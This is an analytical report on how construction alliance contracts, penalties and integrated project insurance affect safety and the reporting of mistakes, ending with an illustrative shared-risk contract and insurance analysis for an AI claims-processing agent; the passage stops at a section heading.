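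Contractors have reasons to say this, since few would want to tell a client that their safety standards depend on how they get paid, and they also disliked the penalties. Their comments on spending suggest that the contract does matter somewhat. A project director who had worked for a fixed price, alongside firms whose costs the client reimbursed, thought those firms spent more on safety. He considered some of that spending excessive, such as screens to catch dropped bolts where nobody could be standing underneath. Under a fixed price, the contractor would have paid for those screens out of its profit.

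The contract can also affect when the builder joins. Another contractor's manager explained that a builder involved early enough can have the design changed to use ready-made concrete panels, which may avoid the dangerous work of putting up scaffolding and on-site moulds. It is usually too late to make this change once the design is finished.

The penalties could cost the client money even if nobody got hurt. One client doubled a possible penalty from A$5 million to A$10 million when its project grew from two sites to four. The contractor said the larger penalty would not make it work harder on safety, and offered to lower its price by about A$1 million if the client restored the smaller one. If that A$1 million covered only its expected loss, the contractor put the chance of paying the extra A$5 million at about one in five. Some interviewees thought penalties might do more to change smaller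 firms, which often managed safety less well than the big contractors.

Contractors on the Regional Rail Link learned from each other without a shared penalty. The client held a monthly meeting for the safety managers of its separate contracts. The managers discussed recent incidents and equipment they had tried, including what had failed. The client kept written notes for later projects.

### The London Olympics and Crossrail

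The builders of London's 2012 Olympic venues worked 62 million hours without a death. They had 0.17 accidents per 100,000 hours, compared with a British construction average of 0.55. At the average rate, the same work would have produced about 340 accidents instead of about 105. Amentum's *Improving Safety Culture During the Construction Phase of Nuclear New Build Projects* (2025), a report for Britain's nuclear regulator, more cautiously describes the rate as less than half the industry average. The project still missed its ambitious benchmark of 0.1.

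The RMIT researchers slightly overstate their conclusion that the Olympics and Crossrail, a new railway under London, achieved excellent safety without financial incentives for it. Olympic contractors could earn a share of savings, but would have received less if they had sacrificed safety to achieve them. A member of the client's safety team could not remember this ever happening. Crossrail's contracts included no payment for safety, but the client's employees received bonuses that depended heavily on it.

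The main contractors on both projects had separate contracts rather than a single alliance agreement. These contracts reimbursed their costs and shared gains and losses on the work. The Olympic contracts also required early warning of problems. The client published its safety standard before choosing contractors and asked bidders how they would help meet it. The main contractors had to adopt a no-blame culture, report accidents and serious near misses every month, and survey their workers about safety. The surveys drew almost 10,000 responses from 20 companies between 2008 and 2011.

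Amentum also reports that more than 40 per cent of the workforce had health concerns such as high blood pressure, and that many people skipped breakfast, so the client provided health services and cheap breakfasts. But the Olympics had advantages that most projects lack. People were proud to work there, and construction lasted long enough for workers to form new safety habits.

Crossrail gave each contractor a safety score and published the results in a league table. Its staff visited sites twice a year, and a monthly index measured preventive work. Crossrail changed the index as it learned from accidents. When it found that poor communication had contributed to several incidents, it added a measure of whether small crews had a second briefing just before starting a task. Contractors competed for good scores, partly because future clients could easily find out who had done badly.

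In the year to March 2015, Crossrail's rate of injuries serious enough to report to the authorities fell by 45 per cent. The lost-time injury rate fell by 35 per cent, just short of the 40 per cent target. These figures cover only one year and do not include a count of deaths. A league table can give contractors a reason to hide injuries, although the site visits and the focus on preventive work probably weakened that incentive.

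A safety director at a British client asked his employer to judge him on the number of near-miss reports, counting any opportunity for improvement as a near miss. He wanted ten reports for every actual incident and eventually got 90. This measure rewards openness because hiding a hazard doesn't raise the count, though staff can inflate it with trivial reports, which wastes time.

### Heathrow Terminal 5

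When the airport company BAA built Heathrow's Terminal 5, it went further than an alliance in protecting its suppliers from losses. The terminal opened in 2008, cost more than £4 billion, and was built under an agreement between BAA and its main designers, contractors and manufacturers. The RMIT researchers, drawing on the National Audit Office, report that BAA reimbursed these firms' costs, paid them an agreed profit, and carried all the risk of overruns and delays.

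To improve safety, BAA also hired consultants to run a programme called Incident and Injury Free, which trained supervisors and tried to get senior managers personally involved. Its assessment of performance was based 70 per cent on inputs such as training and attendance at meetings, and 30 per cent on results such as injuries.

The project's major injury rate was reportedly about a third of the industry average, and more than three-quarters of workers surveyed thought the site was the safest they had worked on. But two people died on the project, so the RMIT study is too generous in calling the safety record "exemplary".

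Judging by these figures, freeing suppliers from shared losses did not make them careless about injuries. They had other reasons to prevent injuries, including the law and concern for their workers. Those reasons would matter less for mistakes that cost money but hurt nobody, so Terminal 5 is weaker evidence about such mistakes.

### Paying for safety separately in Hong Kong

In 1996 the Hong Kong government took safety costs out of competitive bidding for its larger construction contracts, so bidders could not win by cutting their safety budgets. Its Pay for Safety Scheme set aside about 2 per cent of the contract sum for items such as a safety officer, weekly inspections and training. The contractor received the money after an independent audit confirmed the work. Because the payments were for preventive work, reporting an injury did not automatically cost the contractor a bonus.

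Between 1998 and 2007, the recorded accident rate in Hong Kong's construction industry fell by about 76 per cent, from 248 per 1,000 workers to 61, and the death rate fell by 47 per cent. The RMIT researchers acknowledge that nobody can tell how much of this was due to the scheme. The figures cover the whole industry, while the scheme applied mainly to public projects, and the government introduced other safety measures too.

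The smaller fall in deaths is also a reason for caution. Deaths are much harder to hide than minor injuries, so part of the improvement in the accident rate may have come from firms reporting fewer accidents. The scheme's inspections and training may also have prevented minor accidents more easily than fatal ones. Critics found the scheme bureaucratic and expensive to run, and paying for a list of activities does not guarantee that contractors do them well.

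### Fourteen articles on safety in alliances

In *On occupational safety management in construction alliance projects*, Salomäki, Reiman and Haapasalo (2022) reviewed research on how alliances manage safety. Their search of three databases in September 2020 returned 411 results, but only 14 articles were relevant, nine of them in academic journals. Most discussed shared values such as trust and openness but gave few details of what was measured. One described an alliance in which safety determined half of the incentive payments, but did not explain how the alliance scored safety. The 14 include the main account of the Barwon alliance, which the review mistakenly places in Western Australia.

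Salomäki and colleagues also interviewed eight people from two Finnish alliances building tramways in Helsinki and Tampere. Salomäki was a safety manager at a light-rail contractor. Both alliances based bonuses on the lost-time injury rate and the results of weekly site inspections. The inspections measure site conditions, so hiding an injury does not improve the inspection score. One manager credited the inspections with keeping work areas in order.

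The injury rate unexpectedly led to better record-keeping. People had been logging only some of their working hours, which made the rate look too high, so the project introduced an easier way to log them. If an alliance has four injuries in a million hours of work but records only 800,000 of those hours, its recorded rate is five per million. Recording all the hours lowers the rate to four without making the site any safer.

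As at Barwon, some of the Finnish subcontractors were outside the alliance and had their own ways of working. Interviewees said they had added penalties to the subcontractors' contracts. One project manager wanted to include subcontractors in the safety bonus. This would give them more reason to prevent injuries, but also a new reason to hide any that occurred.

A later thesis from the University of Oulu, *Connections between occupational safety and health management and safety culture development*, studied the Helsinki tramway in more detail. Because its data came from one alliance, it can't show whether people would have been safer under another contract. The American IPD study did compare two groups of projects, and it found no significant difference in recordable injuries.

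A comparison based on deaths would be harder to manipulate but would need a very large sample. At Hong Kong's 2007 death rate of 0.379 per 1,000 workers, a project employing 2,000 people for four years would have about three deaths on average. Even if alliances halved that rate, many would still have at least as many deaths as ordinary projects by chance.

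## The Dudley College buildings and insurance in place of claims

Insurance can give a firm another reason to keep quiet about a mistake. Architects and engineers normally carry professional indemnity insurance, which covers claims that their work was negligent. Marsh Commercial's *How integrated project insurance (IPI) is changing UK construction project risk* (2026), an insurance broker's article, explains that these policies pay only on proof of fault.

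Suppose an engineer realises, after the steel has arrived, that she specified a beam that is too small. Telling the builder that afternoon would save the project money. But liability policies commonly forbid a firm to admit liability without the insurer's consent, because an admission would make a claim harder to defend. She can usually report the facts without admitting liability, but that distinction is hard to maintain in a site meeting, so her firm may prefer her to say nothing until a lawyer has reviewed the problem. *Improving Collaboration in Construction* (Connaughton and Weller, 2013) describes a similar argument, that separate insurance for each firm encourages people to avoid risk instead of working together.

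Proving fault is also expensive. Marsh Commercial says legal and forensic work takes up to 80 per cent of the cost of professional indemnity claims, leaving as little as 20 per cent for repairing the defect. It names no source for the figure, and it sells the insurance that would replace such claims.

A no-blame clause removes much of the engineer's reason to stay silent, but it can also stop her insurance from paying. If nobody can sue her firm, the firm has no liability to insure, and the alliance has to pay for the new beam itself.

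### One policy for everybody

Integrated Project Insurance (IPI) is a British attempt to solve this problem. Integrated Project Initiatives developed it with the brokers Griffiths & Armour, and the government included it in a 2011 list of new contracting methods to trial. Integrated Project Initiatives, which owns the scheme, also wrote the official guidance, *Guidance for the IPI Model* (2014). The fullest account of the first project is Constructing Excellence's *Insurance Backed Alliancing*, a 2018 prospectus from an industry body and a consortium that included the scheme's promoters. The prospectus openly describes several failures, but it was also written to recruit new clients.

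Under IPI, the client, designers and main builders sign an alliance contract and take out one policy together. In *The IPI Model in Action*, Thomas lists four kinds of cover: damage to the works, harm to outsiders, cost overruns, and latent defects for 12 years after completion. The overrun cover replaces professional indemnity insurance. It pays when the project exceeds its target cost by more than an agreed excess, regardless of who was at fault.

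The insurers also give up subrogation, the right to sue whoever caused a loss and recover what they paid. Thomas, who works for Integrated Project Initiatives, concludes that nobody needs to hide mistakes. Unlike the no-blame clause at Barwon, the policy covers suppliers as well as the firms that sign the alliance contract.

Three outsiders watch the project. A facilitator helps the team work together, a technical assurer checks that the design is sound, and a financial assurer checks that the target cost allows enough for risk. They report to the client and the insurers, and the insurers start the overrun cover only after all three report favourably.

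### The layers of cover at Advance II

Dudley College, in the English West Midlands, was the first client to complete a building this way. The building, Advance II, is a teaching block with a large hangar where students practise construction. The college had planned to wait until 2018 to start, so that it could save a reserve for cost overruns, but insurance against them let it begin earlier.

The alliance had six members: the college, an architect, a structural engineer, a builder, a building services contractor and a firm that coordinated the digital model. They agreed a target cost of just under £10 million. At first they expected to bear the first £500,000 of any overrun, with the insurers paying the next £2 million. That would have moved the risk to the insurers abruptly. The members instead agreed to pay the first £390,000 in full and a tenth of the next layer, and the insurers the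 other nine-tenths.

| Overrun | Alliance members pay | Insurers pay | College pays in addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| £180,000 (roughly what happened) | £180,000 | £0 | £0 |
| £390,000 | £390,000 | £0 | £0 |
| £500,000 | £401,000 | £99,000 | £0 |
| £1,000,000 | £451,000 | £549,000 | £0 |
| £2,390,000 | £590,000 | £1,800,000 | £0 |
| £3,000,000 | £590,000 | £1,800,000 | £610,000 |

The prospectus gives £590,000 as the most the members could lose, which implies a shared layer of £2 million. It also gives the insurers' limit as £2 million, which is slightly inconsistent, since their nine-tenths of that layer would be £1.8 million. The college would have paid for anything beyond the insured limit.

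All but one of the members took equal shares. With six equal shares, each member would have paid about 17p of every extra pound up to £390,000, but less than 2p after that. The insurance therefore weakened the members' reason to control costs when the project was going badly. Under the usual alliance formula, though, the firms pay nothing once they have lost their fees, and the owner has no insurer to pay the rest.

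The premium was 4 per cent of the project cost, or about £400,000. That included the facilitator, the assurers and the 12 years of defects cover. Insurers had no past claims on which to base the price of the overrun cover, and they added 1.5 percentage points to their first indicative price. Settling the terms delayed the project by about eight weeks.

### Problems the partners didn't mention

Advance II cost about 1.8 per cent more than its target. The firms paid over 80 per cent of the £180,000 overrun and the college paid the rest. The overrun was smaller than the excess, so the insurers paid none of it. The project never tested the overrun cover, the newest part of the model, although Thomas's slides describe the model as "successfully stress tested".

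The slides also put the building's cost at 6.5 per cent below the college's investment target, the most it was prepared to spend. That was the saving when the parties agreed the target cost, but it fell to nearer 5 per cent after the overrun. Marsh Commercial repeats the 6.5 per cent and reports that the project came within 1 per cent of its budget, which doesn't match the prospectus either.

Some of the team's mistakes came from firms working alone. According to Constructing Excellence's *Trial project* report on Advance II, partners under pressure to get planning permission produced drawings without the others, and the team later had to undo this work, which wasted time and money. Somebody also changed the façade design without involving the rest of the team. Neither account gives the cost of these mistakes, but an alliance normally treats such work as a project cost, so all six members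 probably shared it.

According to the prospectus, the partners also let through changes that were bound to cause delay or extra cost, and were reluctant to raise them with the college before agreeing the target. Some were improvements they had offered the college without working out the price. The full effect on cost and time became clear only towards the end of construction. The contract required the alliance's board to settle the consequences of such changes as they arose, but the board left the formal settlement until the end.

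According to the prospectus, the firms didn't mention the extra costs earlier because they were enthusiastic about the new model and wanted to please the client. They may also have worried that a higher target would stop the project, because the college had set a firm limit on its spending. Fear of a lawsuit can't explain the delay, since the partners had given up the right to sue each other. The painshare formula can't explain it either, because by mentioning the costs earlier the firms could have asked for a higher target and paid less of the overrun themselves.

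The reports on the building itself are more favourable. A few weeks before the handover, the college's representative said the firms were finding and correcting small defects before the college had to look for them. The prospectus reports "remarkably few" defects at handover but gives no number. It also doesn't trace any physical defect from discovery to repair, so it can't show whether people reported faults sooner than they would have under an ordinary contract.

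The University of Reading studied the project independently of the builders, but not of the scheme's promoters. *Trialling a new approach to interdisciplinary collaboration in UK construction* (Connaughton and Collinge, 2021) explains that the people who created IPI both facilitated the project and belonged to the research consortium. One of the two authors spent three and a half days a week with the team, and the study drew on 45 interviews with 25 people. It found that the team learned to collaborate mainly by doing the work, rather than by agreeing beforehand what collaboration meant. The three workshops it analyses took place between February and July 2015, before construction began, so they provide little evidence of how people behaved when something went wrong on site.

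### The second building

The college used IPI again for its Institute of Transformational Technologies, a three-storey building for engineering and medical technology. The main sources are Constructing Excellence's *Trial project* report on the institute, by Martin Davis of Integrated Project Initiatives, and *Case study*, a British government web page that relies heavily on the college's own assessment.

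| | Advance II | Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Target cost when cover began | Just under £10m | £17.36m |
| Final result | About £180,000 over target | £269,000 under a revised target of £17.69m |
| Original completion date | 2 June 2017 | 21 June 2021 |
| Date after agreed extensions | 11 August 2017 | 23 August 2021 |
| Actual completion | 8 September 2017 | 23 August 2021 |

The institute's final cost was £17.42 million, about £58,000 above the target that applied when cover began. The alliance later raised the target by £327,000 to allow for Covid-19, a late power connection and late information from the college about furniture and equipment. The firms could hardly have prevented any of these, so the adjustment seems fair, but without it the project would show a small overrun instead of a saving. Davis counts the building as on time after a nine-week extension, while *Case study* describes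 it as four weeks behind schedule.

The members bore the first £875,000 of any overrun. The college's share was 22 per cent, so it stood to lose about £190,000. *Case study* reports that the arrangement covered overruns of up to £3.5 million, though the limit was about £2.6 million according to the alliance's figures. Insurers again paid nothing for an overrun, and the college received £59,000 of the saving. But it had to pay about £210,000 for Covid-19 costs, which the policy did not cover.

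Constructing Excellence lists several problems that the alliance handled without raising the target or moving the completion date. Flooding outside the building forced the team to change the order of work, material shortages led to redesigns, and a pond needed changes to its construction and finish to look right and be easy enough to maintain. The pond is the nearest thing to a defect that either source describes. Neither explains who noticed the problem or which firm fixed it, but the formula determined who paid. If the changes had cost £10,000, the saving would have fallen by that amount, with the college losing £2,200 and the firms £7,800.

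### Why outside checking may matter as much as shared losses

Members of an alliance share gains and losses only until the project ends, so the partners at Paradise Dam had little financial reason to test the concrete. An insurer that covers latent defects for 12 years has a reason to want such tests.

Suppose a hidden fault would cost £1 million to repair six years after completion, and an inspection during construction would cut the chance of it from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. The inspection is worth £40,000 to the insurer. It is worth nothing to the firms under the painshare formula, because they will have settled their accounts by then. They might still want it to protect their reputations. (These figures are invented.)

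Advance II counted as complete only when the technical assurer had signed it off and the defects cover had begun, so the assurer could delay the handover if it was not satisfied.

The insurers' interests don't always match the client's. An insurer that pays for overruns would prefer a generous target, so its financial assurer has little reason to object to padding. At Dudley, the check on padding had to come from the college's spending limit. The insurers also steered the institute's team away from a timber frame early on, although timber might have had a smaller carbon footprint than steel.

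The outsiders are not completely independent either. The facilitator has to tell the insurers whether the team is collaborating well enough for cover to begin. At both buildings, the facilitator was Integrated Project Initiatives, which owned the model and needed the trials to go ahead. Rider Levett Bucknall, the financial assurer, also calculated the specialised benchmark that the promoters used to put the institute's saving at £613,000 instead of £269,000.

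The technical assurer at Advance II was a Belgian firm, SECO, working with a local partner. It reviewed the designs online and attended meetings only occasionally, because attending them all would have cost too much. It could assess a design only after it was drawn, and by then the team might be too committed to change it. The published accounts contain no example of a fault that SECO found.

Both projects used checking and shared losses, so they can't show how much each practice contributed to the result. They also had the same client, facilitator, builder, building services contractor and digital coordinator. The college chose the teams partly on how people behaved in workshops, and its estates staff were experienced. Any of these could explain why the members stayed on good terms.

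One of the college's principals gave much of the credit to two facilitators, one of them Thomas: "I don't think it would have worked without Kevin or without Louise." *Understanding Collaborative Working in a Facilitated Interdisciplinary Environment* (Connaughton and Collinge, 2019), an earlier paper on the same project, also emphasised facilitation, along with the project's structure.

A fairer test would compare alliances with and without outside assurers, and ordinary contracts with and without them. This should be possible, since insurers also sell latent defects cover for buildings under ordinary contracts. The comparison would take years, though. The defects cover on Advance II runs until 2029 and on the institute until 2033, so the results for even these two buildings are incomplete.

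### Slow take-up

*Is ‘integrated project insurance’ finally coming of age?* (2019), from the Royal Institute of British Architects (RIBA), reported that the model's supporters expected more and larger projects to use it that year. The £17 million conversion of Derby's Silk Mill into a museum did use it, and the project's architect spoke enthusiastically about the model in RIBA's *Early adopters endorse IPI as the better procurement model* (2019). Dudley College has since used IPI a third time, to refurbish its animal care facilities.

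By July 2026, however, Marsh Commercial estimated that only about 1 per cent of British projects used any kind of alliance. The share with IPI must be smaller, because many alliances don't use it. Marsh Commercial blames the construction industry's wariness of new methods and the degree of trust the model requires. Clients also have to change their insurance when they change their contract because, according to Marsh's *How Integrated Project Insurance is Changing Construction Project Risk*, ordinary construction policies are incompatible with alliance contracts.

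The college could not use its government grants to pay the premium, and it struggled to find a bank that would open the separate project account the model calls for. *Case study* warns that the long planning stage may rule out IPI for projects with tight funding deadlines. It also gives the scheme's range as £12 million to £25 million, which excludes most small buildings and all the largest ones.

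The price has been less of a problem than it first seemed. The promoters expected the total to settle at around 3 per cent of project cost. For the institute, the college paid a premium of about 1.5 per cent of the design and construction budget, plus 1.5 to 2 per cent of the project cost for the facilitator. It offset some of this with savings on project management and other insurance.

Insurers may be harder to persuade than clients. Large claims in Britain and abroad had made them reluctant to cover cost overruns at all. They also need a record of losses to set a price, and two projects whose costs never reached the insured layer provide very little data.

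## A shared-risk contract for an AI agent, worked through

As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly available signed contract that makes a model provider, a tool provider and a deployer share one another's losses. Several writers have proposed pooling the cost of AI failures, but most of their schemes would spread losses across an industry rather than among the few firms behind one service.

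### Proposals for pooling AI losses

The closest proposal is in *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026), which calls for separate mutual funds for finance, healthcare and human resources. Sellers of AI systems and the organisations that use them would have to join once they passed a certain size. The model is the protection and indemnity clubs that shipowners began to form in 1855, when insurers were unwilling to cover crew injuries or damage to other people's property. Twelve clubs now cover more than 90 per cent of the world's ocean-going tonnage. In Afroze's scheme, an injured person would claim from the fund without having to prove fault. Each fund would pay losses of up to $50 million itself, all the funds would share the next $450 million, and reinsurers would cover losses above that.

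The fund would then try to recover the money from any member whose negligence or rule-breaking had caused the failure, so a member that discovered its own fault would still have a reason to keep quiet. Members would also have little reason to check each other's work, since in a fund of 200 equal members each would bear half a per cent of a loss.

Other proposals cover only the developers of the most advanced models. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) recommends requiring these firms to insure against specific catastrophes and encouraging them to form a mutual insurer. Policymakers could also threaten to make insurance companies cover them jointly. An article in Lawfare proposes that when one such firm causes a catastrophe it can't pay for, the others should pay the excess in proportion to their riskiness, estimated from figures such as computing power and revenue. These schemes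 would give rival developers a reason to watch each other, but they would not connect a developer with the companies that supply its customers' tools.

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) reviews further ideas, including public guarantees and money staked in advance behind an autonomous agent. Most of the documents that firms can already use are for two parties. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) points to sample clauses from the Society for Computers & Law that help a model supplier and its customer divide their duties under the AI Act. The shared budgets that Mayer Brown describes also bind one buyer and one specialist.

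The following contract is therefore only an illustration. It applies the terms of a construction alliance to an invented AI service, and all its figures are invented.

### Four signatories

A health insurer, or health plan, uses an AI agent to process claims from a hospital group. The agent runs on another company's language model. For each claim, it fetches the patient's record from the hospital group through a small firm's connector, compares the treatment with the patient's policy, and either pays the claim or passes it to a member of staff. It handles 2 million claims a year.

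All four organisations sign. The health plan is the deployer, and it pays the model provider $5 million a year and the connector firm $2 million. The hospital group, which is the resource owner, joins because wrong payments and leaked records would hurt it, and because it hopes to get paid sooner.

At the start of each year, every signatory pays a stake into a joint account, so the others don't have to recover the money from a partner that goes bankrupt. The health plan pays in $2 million, the model provider $1 million, the hospital group $600,000 and the connector firm $400,000. The pool totals $4 million, and the signatories share any gain or loss in proportion to their stakes, at 50, 25, 15 and 10 per cent. Each of the two suppliers stakes a fifth of its annual fee, an amount that stands in for its profit.

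### Decisions, logs and fault reports

The agent starts with permission to pay claims of up to $5,000. All four signatories must agree to widen its permissions, but any one of them can suspend the agent. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* leaves the question of who may suspend or revoke an agent's approval to further research. Giving each signatory that power is reasonable here because a false alarm only sends the claims back to staff.

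Mayer Brown recommends joint decisions on significant changes to model versions, prompts, permissions and integrations. But a model provider can't let four organisations vote on a model that thousands of others use. Instead, the provider promises 60 days' notice of any change and keeps the old version running in the meantime, while the other three decide when to switch. Urgent security repairs can go ahead at once, followed by a new test.

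Each party keeps a log of what its part of the service did and shows the relevant entries to the others after a fault. Without this term, an investigator may find that another company controls the logs she needs. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* also warns that a medical agent's audit trail may contain intimate patient information. The shared log therefore records which file the agent opened, when, and under which model version, while the contents stay with the hospital group. Staff may still dislike the extra records. Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Capture*, surveyed 100 practitioners and found evidence that employees resist record-keeping imposed for accountability.

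A signatory must report a suspected fault within 24 hours, even if it doesn't yet know the cause. In return, the others promise not to sue over the fault, and the health plan promises not to hold a prompt report against a supplier when deciding whether to renew its contract. Because a promise between firms may not reassure their staff and subcontractors, as at Barwon, each signatory also promises not to punish employees or subcontractors who report an honest mistake. Anyone who doubts that promise can report in confidence to an outside assessor.

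The assessor tests every significant change, measures the agent's errors and can block a release. Weil (2026) argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that developers have a conflict of interest when they pick their own safety auditors. In this contract, the health plan and the hospital group choose the assessor together. The health plan would gain from underpaid claims and the hospital group from overpaid ones, so neither is likely to accept an assessor who favours the other.

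The promise not to sue does not cover deliberate wrongdoing, hiding a known fault, or using patients' records for purposes outside the contract, such as training a model.

Any signatory can leave on six months' notice, and the hospital group can cut off access to its records immediately. A departing member's stake stays in the account for another year in case a fault from its time under the contract is discovered. If a supplier leaves, the health plan receives the agent's instructions, settings and tests, because Mayer Brown warns that the knowledge needed to run an agent may be in these and not in any manual.

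### Expected errors in place of a target cost

An alliance measures gains and losses against the target cost of a building. A claims agent produces no building, so this contract measures them against the expected cost of the agent's mistakes. The insurer Munich Re already sells something similar, called aiSure. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes aiSure as a policy that pays when an AI system performs worse than a level agreed in advance.

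In a three-month trial, the agent processes claims alongside the staff without paying any. The assessor finds that it gets 2 per cent of them wrong, at an average cost of $75 per error. This works out to $1.50 per claim, or $3 million a year, which becomes the target. The signatories divide any difference between the target and the actual cost of errors and repairs by their agreed shares, and none can lose more than its stake.

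An underpaid claim has to count as an error equal to the full shortfall. Otherwise the health plan would profit from underpaying the hospital group, and the suppliers would earn a bonus for helping.

The assessor estimates errors by rechecking 20,000 random claims a year instead of counting fault reports, so a supplier can't earn a bonus by hiding faults the way firms hid injuries. But if the true error rate were 2 per cent, the sample would usually contain between 360 and 440 errors, so the estimated cost for the year could be wrong by $300,000 by chance. The parties might agree to ignore differences smaller than that.

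### A $1 million repair and a $60 million breach

In the first year, the connector firm releases an update that changes the format of claim numbers. The agent no longer recognises claims it has already paid, and pays 10,000 of them twice. Finding the duplicates, writing off what the health plan can't get back and fixing the connector cost $1 million. Ordinary errors are exactly on target that year, so the four signatories share the $1 million.

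In the second year, a thief steals the connector firm's access tokens, much as in the Drift case, and copies the records of 3 million patients. Investigations, letters and legal settlements cost $20 per patient, or $60 million in total. The health plan must initially pay $45 million and the hospital group $15 million. The table again assumes that ordinary errors are on target.

| Signatory | Share of the repair | Stake lost in the breach | Rest of the breach | Total for the breach |
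|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health plan | $500,000 | $2.0m | $42.0m | $44.0m |
| Model provider | $250,000 | $1.0m | $0 | $1.0m |
| Hospital group | $150,000 | $0.6m | $14.0m | $14.6m |
| Connector firm | $100,000 | $0.4m | $0 | $0.4m |
| Total | $1,000,000 | $4.0m | $56.0m | $60.0m |

The pool covers the whole repair but less than 7 per cent of the breach. The other $56 million stays with the two organisations that originally owed it, and because they promised not to sue, they cannot recover any of it from the connector firm. A pool large enough for the breach would need stakes 15 times as big, so the model provider would have to risk $15 million to earn a fee of $5 million.

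### What AI insurers covered in 2026

Insurance might cover the other $56 million, but by mid-2026 many insurers were preparing to stop covering AI under their ordinary business policies. CSIS reports that American state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of requests to exclude it, and that more than 60 insurers had filed for exclusions that year. A standard exclusion for generative AI in general liability policies took effect on 1 January. W. R. Berkley proposed much broader wording that would exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. In July, the organisation that writes the industry's standard wording confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents. Some insurers may never use these exclusions; AIG secured the option but said it had no current plans to apply it.

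In the meantime, most losses from agents fall under older policies that don't mention AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to agents is in such policies. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance. A small market in specialised cover has also developed.

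| Product | What it covers, according to public descriptions | Limit or restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re aiSure | Performance below an agreed level | A limit on each guarantee |
| Armilla | False or inaccurate output, poor performance, regulatory violations | Up to $25m |
| AIUC | Agents' false output, data leaks, infringement of intellectual property | Up to $50m |
| AXA XL's addition to its cyber policy | Poisoned data, infringement of usage rights, breaches of the EU AI Act | Only for companies with their own models |

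The restriction on AXA XL's product would probably rule out the health plan, which uses a bought-in model.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Where insurers had taken a visible position, about 53 per cent of the positions offered cover, 20 per cent excluded it, and the rest were unclear. These figures probably overstate the cover, because the paper counts a threat as covered if the insurer's marketing says it is. CSIS reproduces a much bleaker table from the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, in which 90 of 112 combinations of AI risk and ordinary business insurance are excluded. The two tables differ largely because the paper includes the new AI insurance products.

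Leung and colleagues also mention a later study that compared insurance coverage with 3,054 reported AI incidents. Seven products covered model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, although the study found no recorded incidents of it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem. A buyer can't assume that insurers cover the failures the buyer is most likely to face.

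The breach could count as a cyberattack, a failure of an AI agent, and an event that a general liability policy excludes, all at once. Leung and colleagues use a theft like the one at Drift as an example of this overlap, which leaves insurers to work out who pays what.

A specialised policy might not cover a loss caused by the model itself. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude failures of bought-in models for now, because three providers supply more than 80 per cent of the business market and one defect could affect thousands of customers. They add that without proper logs it is often impossible to tell a model's mistake from a customer's faulty settings. The shared logs could help the health plan prove an insurance claim, even for a loss far larger than the pool.

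### Getting the model provider to sign

A company with thousands of customers has little reason to negotiate a special contract with one of them. CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid over the previous 12 months. Even large customers often accept terms they would refuse from other suppliers, because they have few model providers to choose from.

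The pool does have one attraction for the provider, a lower maximum loss. Under a 12-month cap, the provider could owe the health plan $5 million if it were at fault. In the pool it can lose only $1 million, although it has to pay no matter who was at fault. It could offer the pool as a standard option, on the same terms for everyone, to avoid negotiating with each customer.

If the provider still refuses, the other three can go ahead without it. If they keep the same proportions, the health plan would pay about $667,000 of the repair, the hospital group $200,000 and the connector firm $133,000. They would lose the provider's promise to report faults, though the health plan might still be able to negotiate advance notice of model changes.

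An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, may have no supplier to sign the contract. The company that hosts or adapts the model can take the provider's place. That company may know little about how the developer trained the model, but it controls which version runs, so the model can't change without its knowledge. If the health plan hosts the model itself, it has to take on the provider's share of the risk.

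### A service that never finishes

An alliance settles its accounts when the project ends, but a claims agent has no end date, and a year from now it may use a different model and handle different claims. The signatories could instead settle once a year and set a new target whenever a significant change takes effect. Mayer Brown similarly advises parties to agree in advance what will trigger a new baseline.

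Setting new targets often would repeat a problem from the Australian alliances, which may have moved their targets towards costs they already expected. The assessor should therefore base each new target on tests run before the change, and not apply it to errors that have already happened.

Faults that emerge slowly are harder to deal with. Holding the stakes for an extra year would leave time to find most duplicate payments, but perhaps not a gradual tendency to underpay claims for one group of patients. Random rechecks might reveal it if the group were large enough.

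### One fault in every pool

Suppose the model provider joins 500 pools like this one, and a bad update causes a $1 million repair in each. The provider would owe each pool $250,000, or $125 million in total. If larger losses used up every pool, it would lose $500 million. For comparison, CSIS cites a report that OpenAI had insurance of up to $300 million for new AI risks in 2025. The provider could cap its losses from all pools at, say, $50 million a year. Each pool would then receive $100,000 towards its repair instead of $250,000, and the other three signatories would have to cover the other $150,000.

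Leung and colleagues found no product that covers one model failure across many policyholders. Insurance works best when losses are independent, but these losses would occur together. The researchers compare six remedies and expect indemnities from model providers to develop first, followed by customers' arrangements to use a second model, mutual pools, reinsurance pools, bonds that pay out after a defined event, and a government guarantee. The bonds don't exist yet because nobody has agreed on a trigger, such as the length of an outage, that reliably tracks insured losses.

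A second model is probably the best option for the claims agent because it can reduce the loss itself. It must come from a different provider, and the assessor must have already tested it with the connector. The health plan would have to pay for those tests even if it never needed the second model.

### People outside the contract

Patients haven't signed the contract, so they can still sue any of the four organisations that the law makes responsible. The Institute for Law & AI, in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), favours letting AI companies divide liability by contract, but not for harm to third parties. To spare patients the work of finding the right company, the signatories could appoint the health plan to receive every claim and pay the valid ones, then divide the cost among themselves.

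Competition law could be a problem when rivals share information. Afroze thinks industry-wide pools would need legal immunity because competitors would cooperate on pricing and safety standards. The four signatories here do different jobs, so their contract should be easier to defend. But the model provider and the connector firm may also belong to a rival health plan's pool, and could reveal to that rival what the first plan pays for treatment.

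The signatories could let only the assessor compare faults across pools, and have it remove names and prices before it warned anyone else. Trout and colleagues suggest a similar voluntary, anonymised database for the whole United States, modelled on the one NASA runs for aviation. Removing names works poorly when only two or three companies make a particular kind of connector, so the signatories would still need legal advice.

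### Whether the waiver makes firms careless

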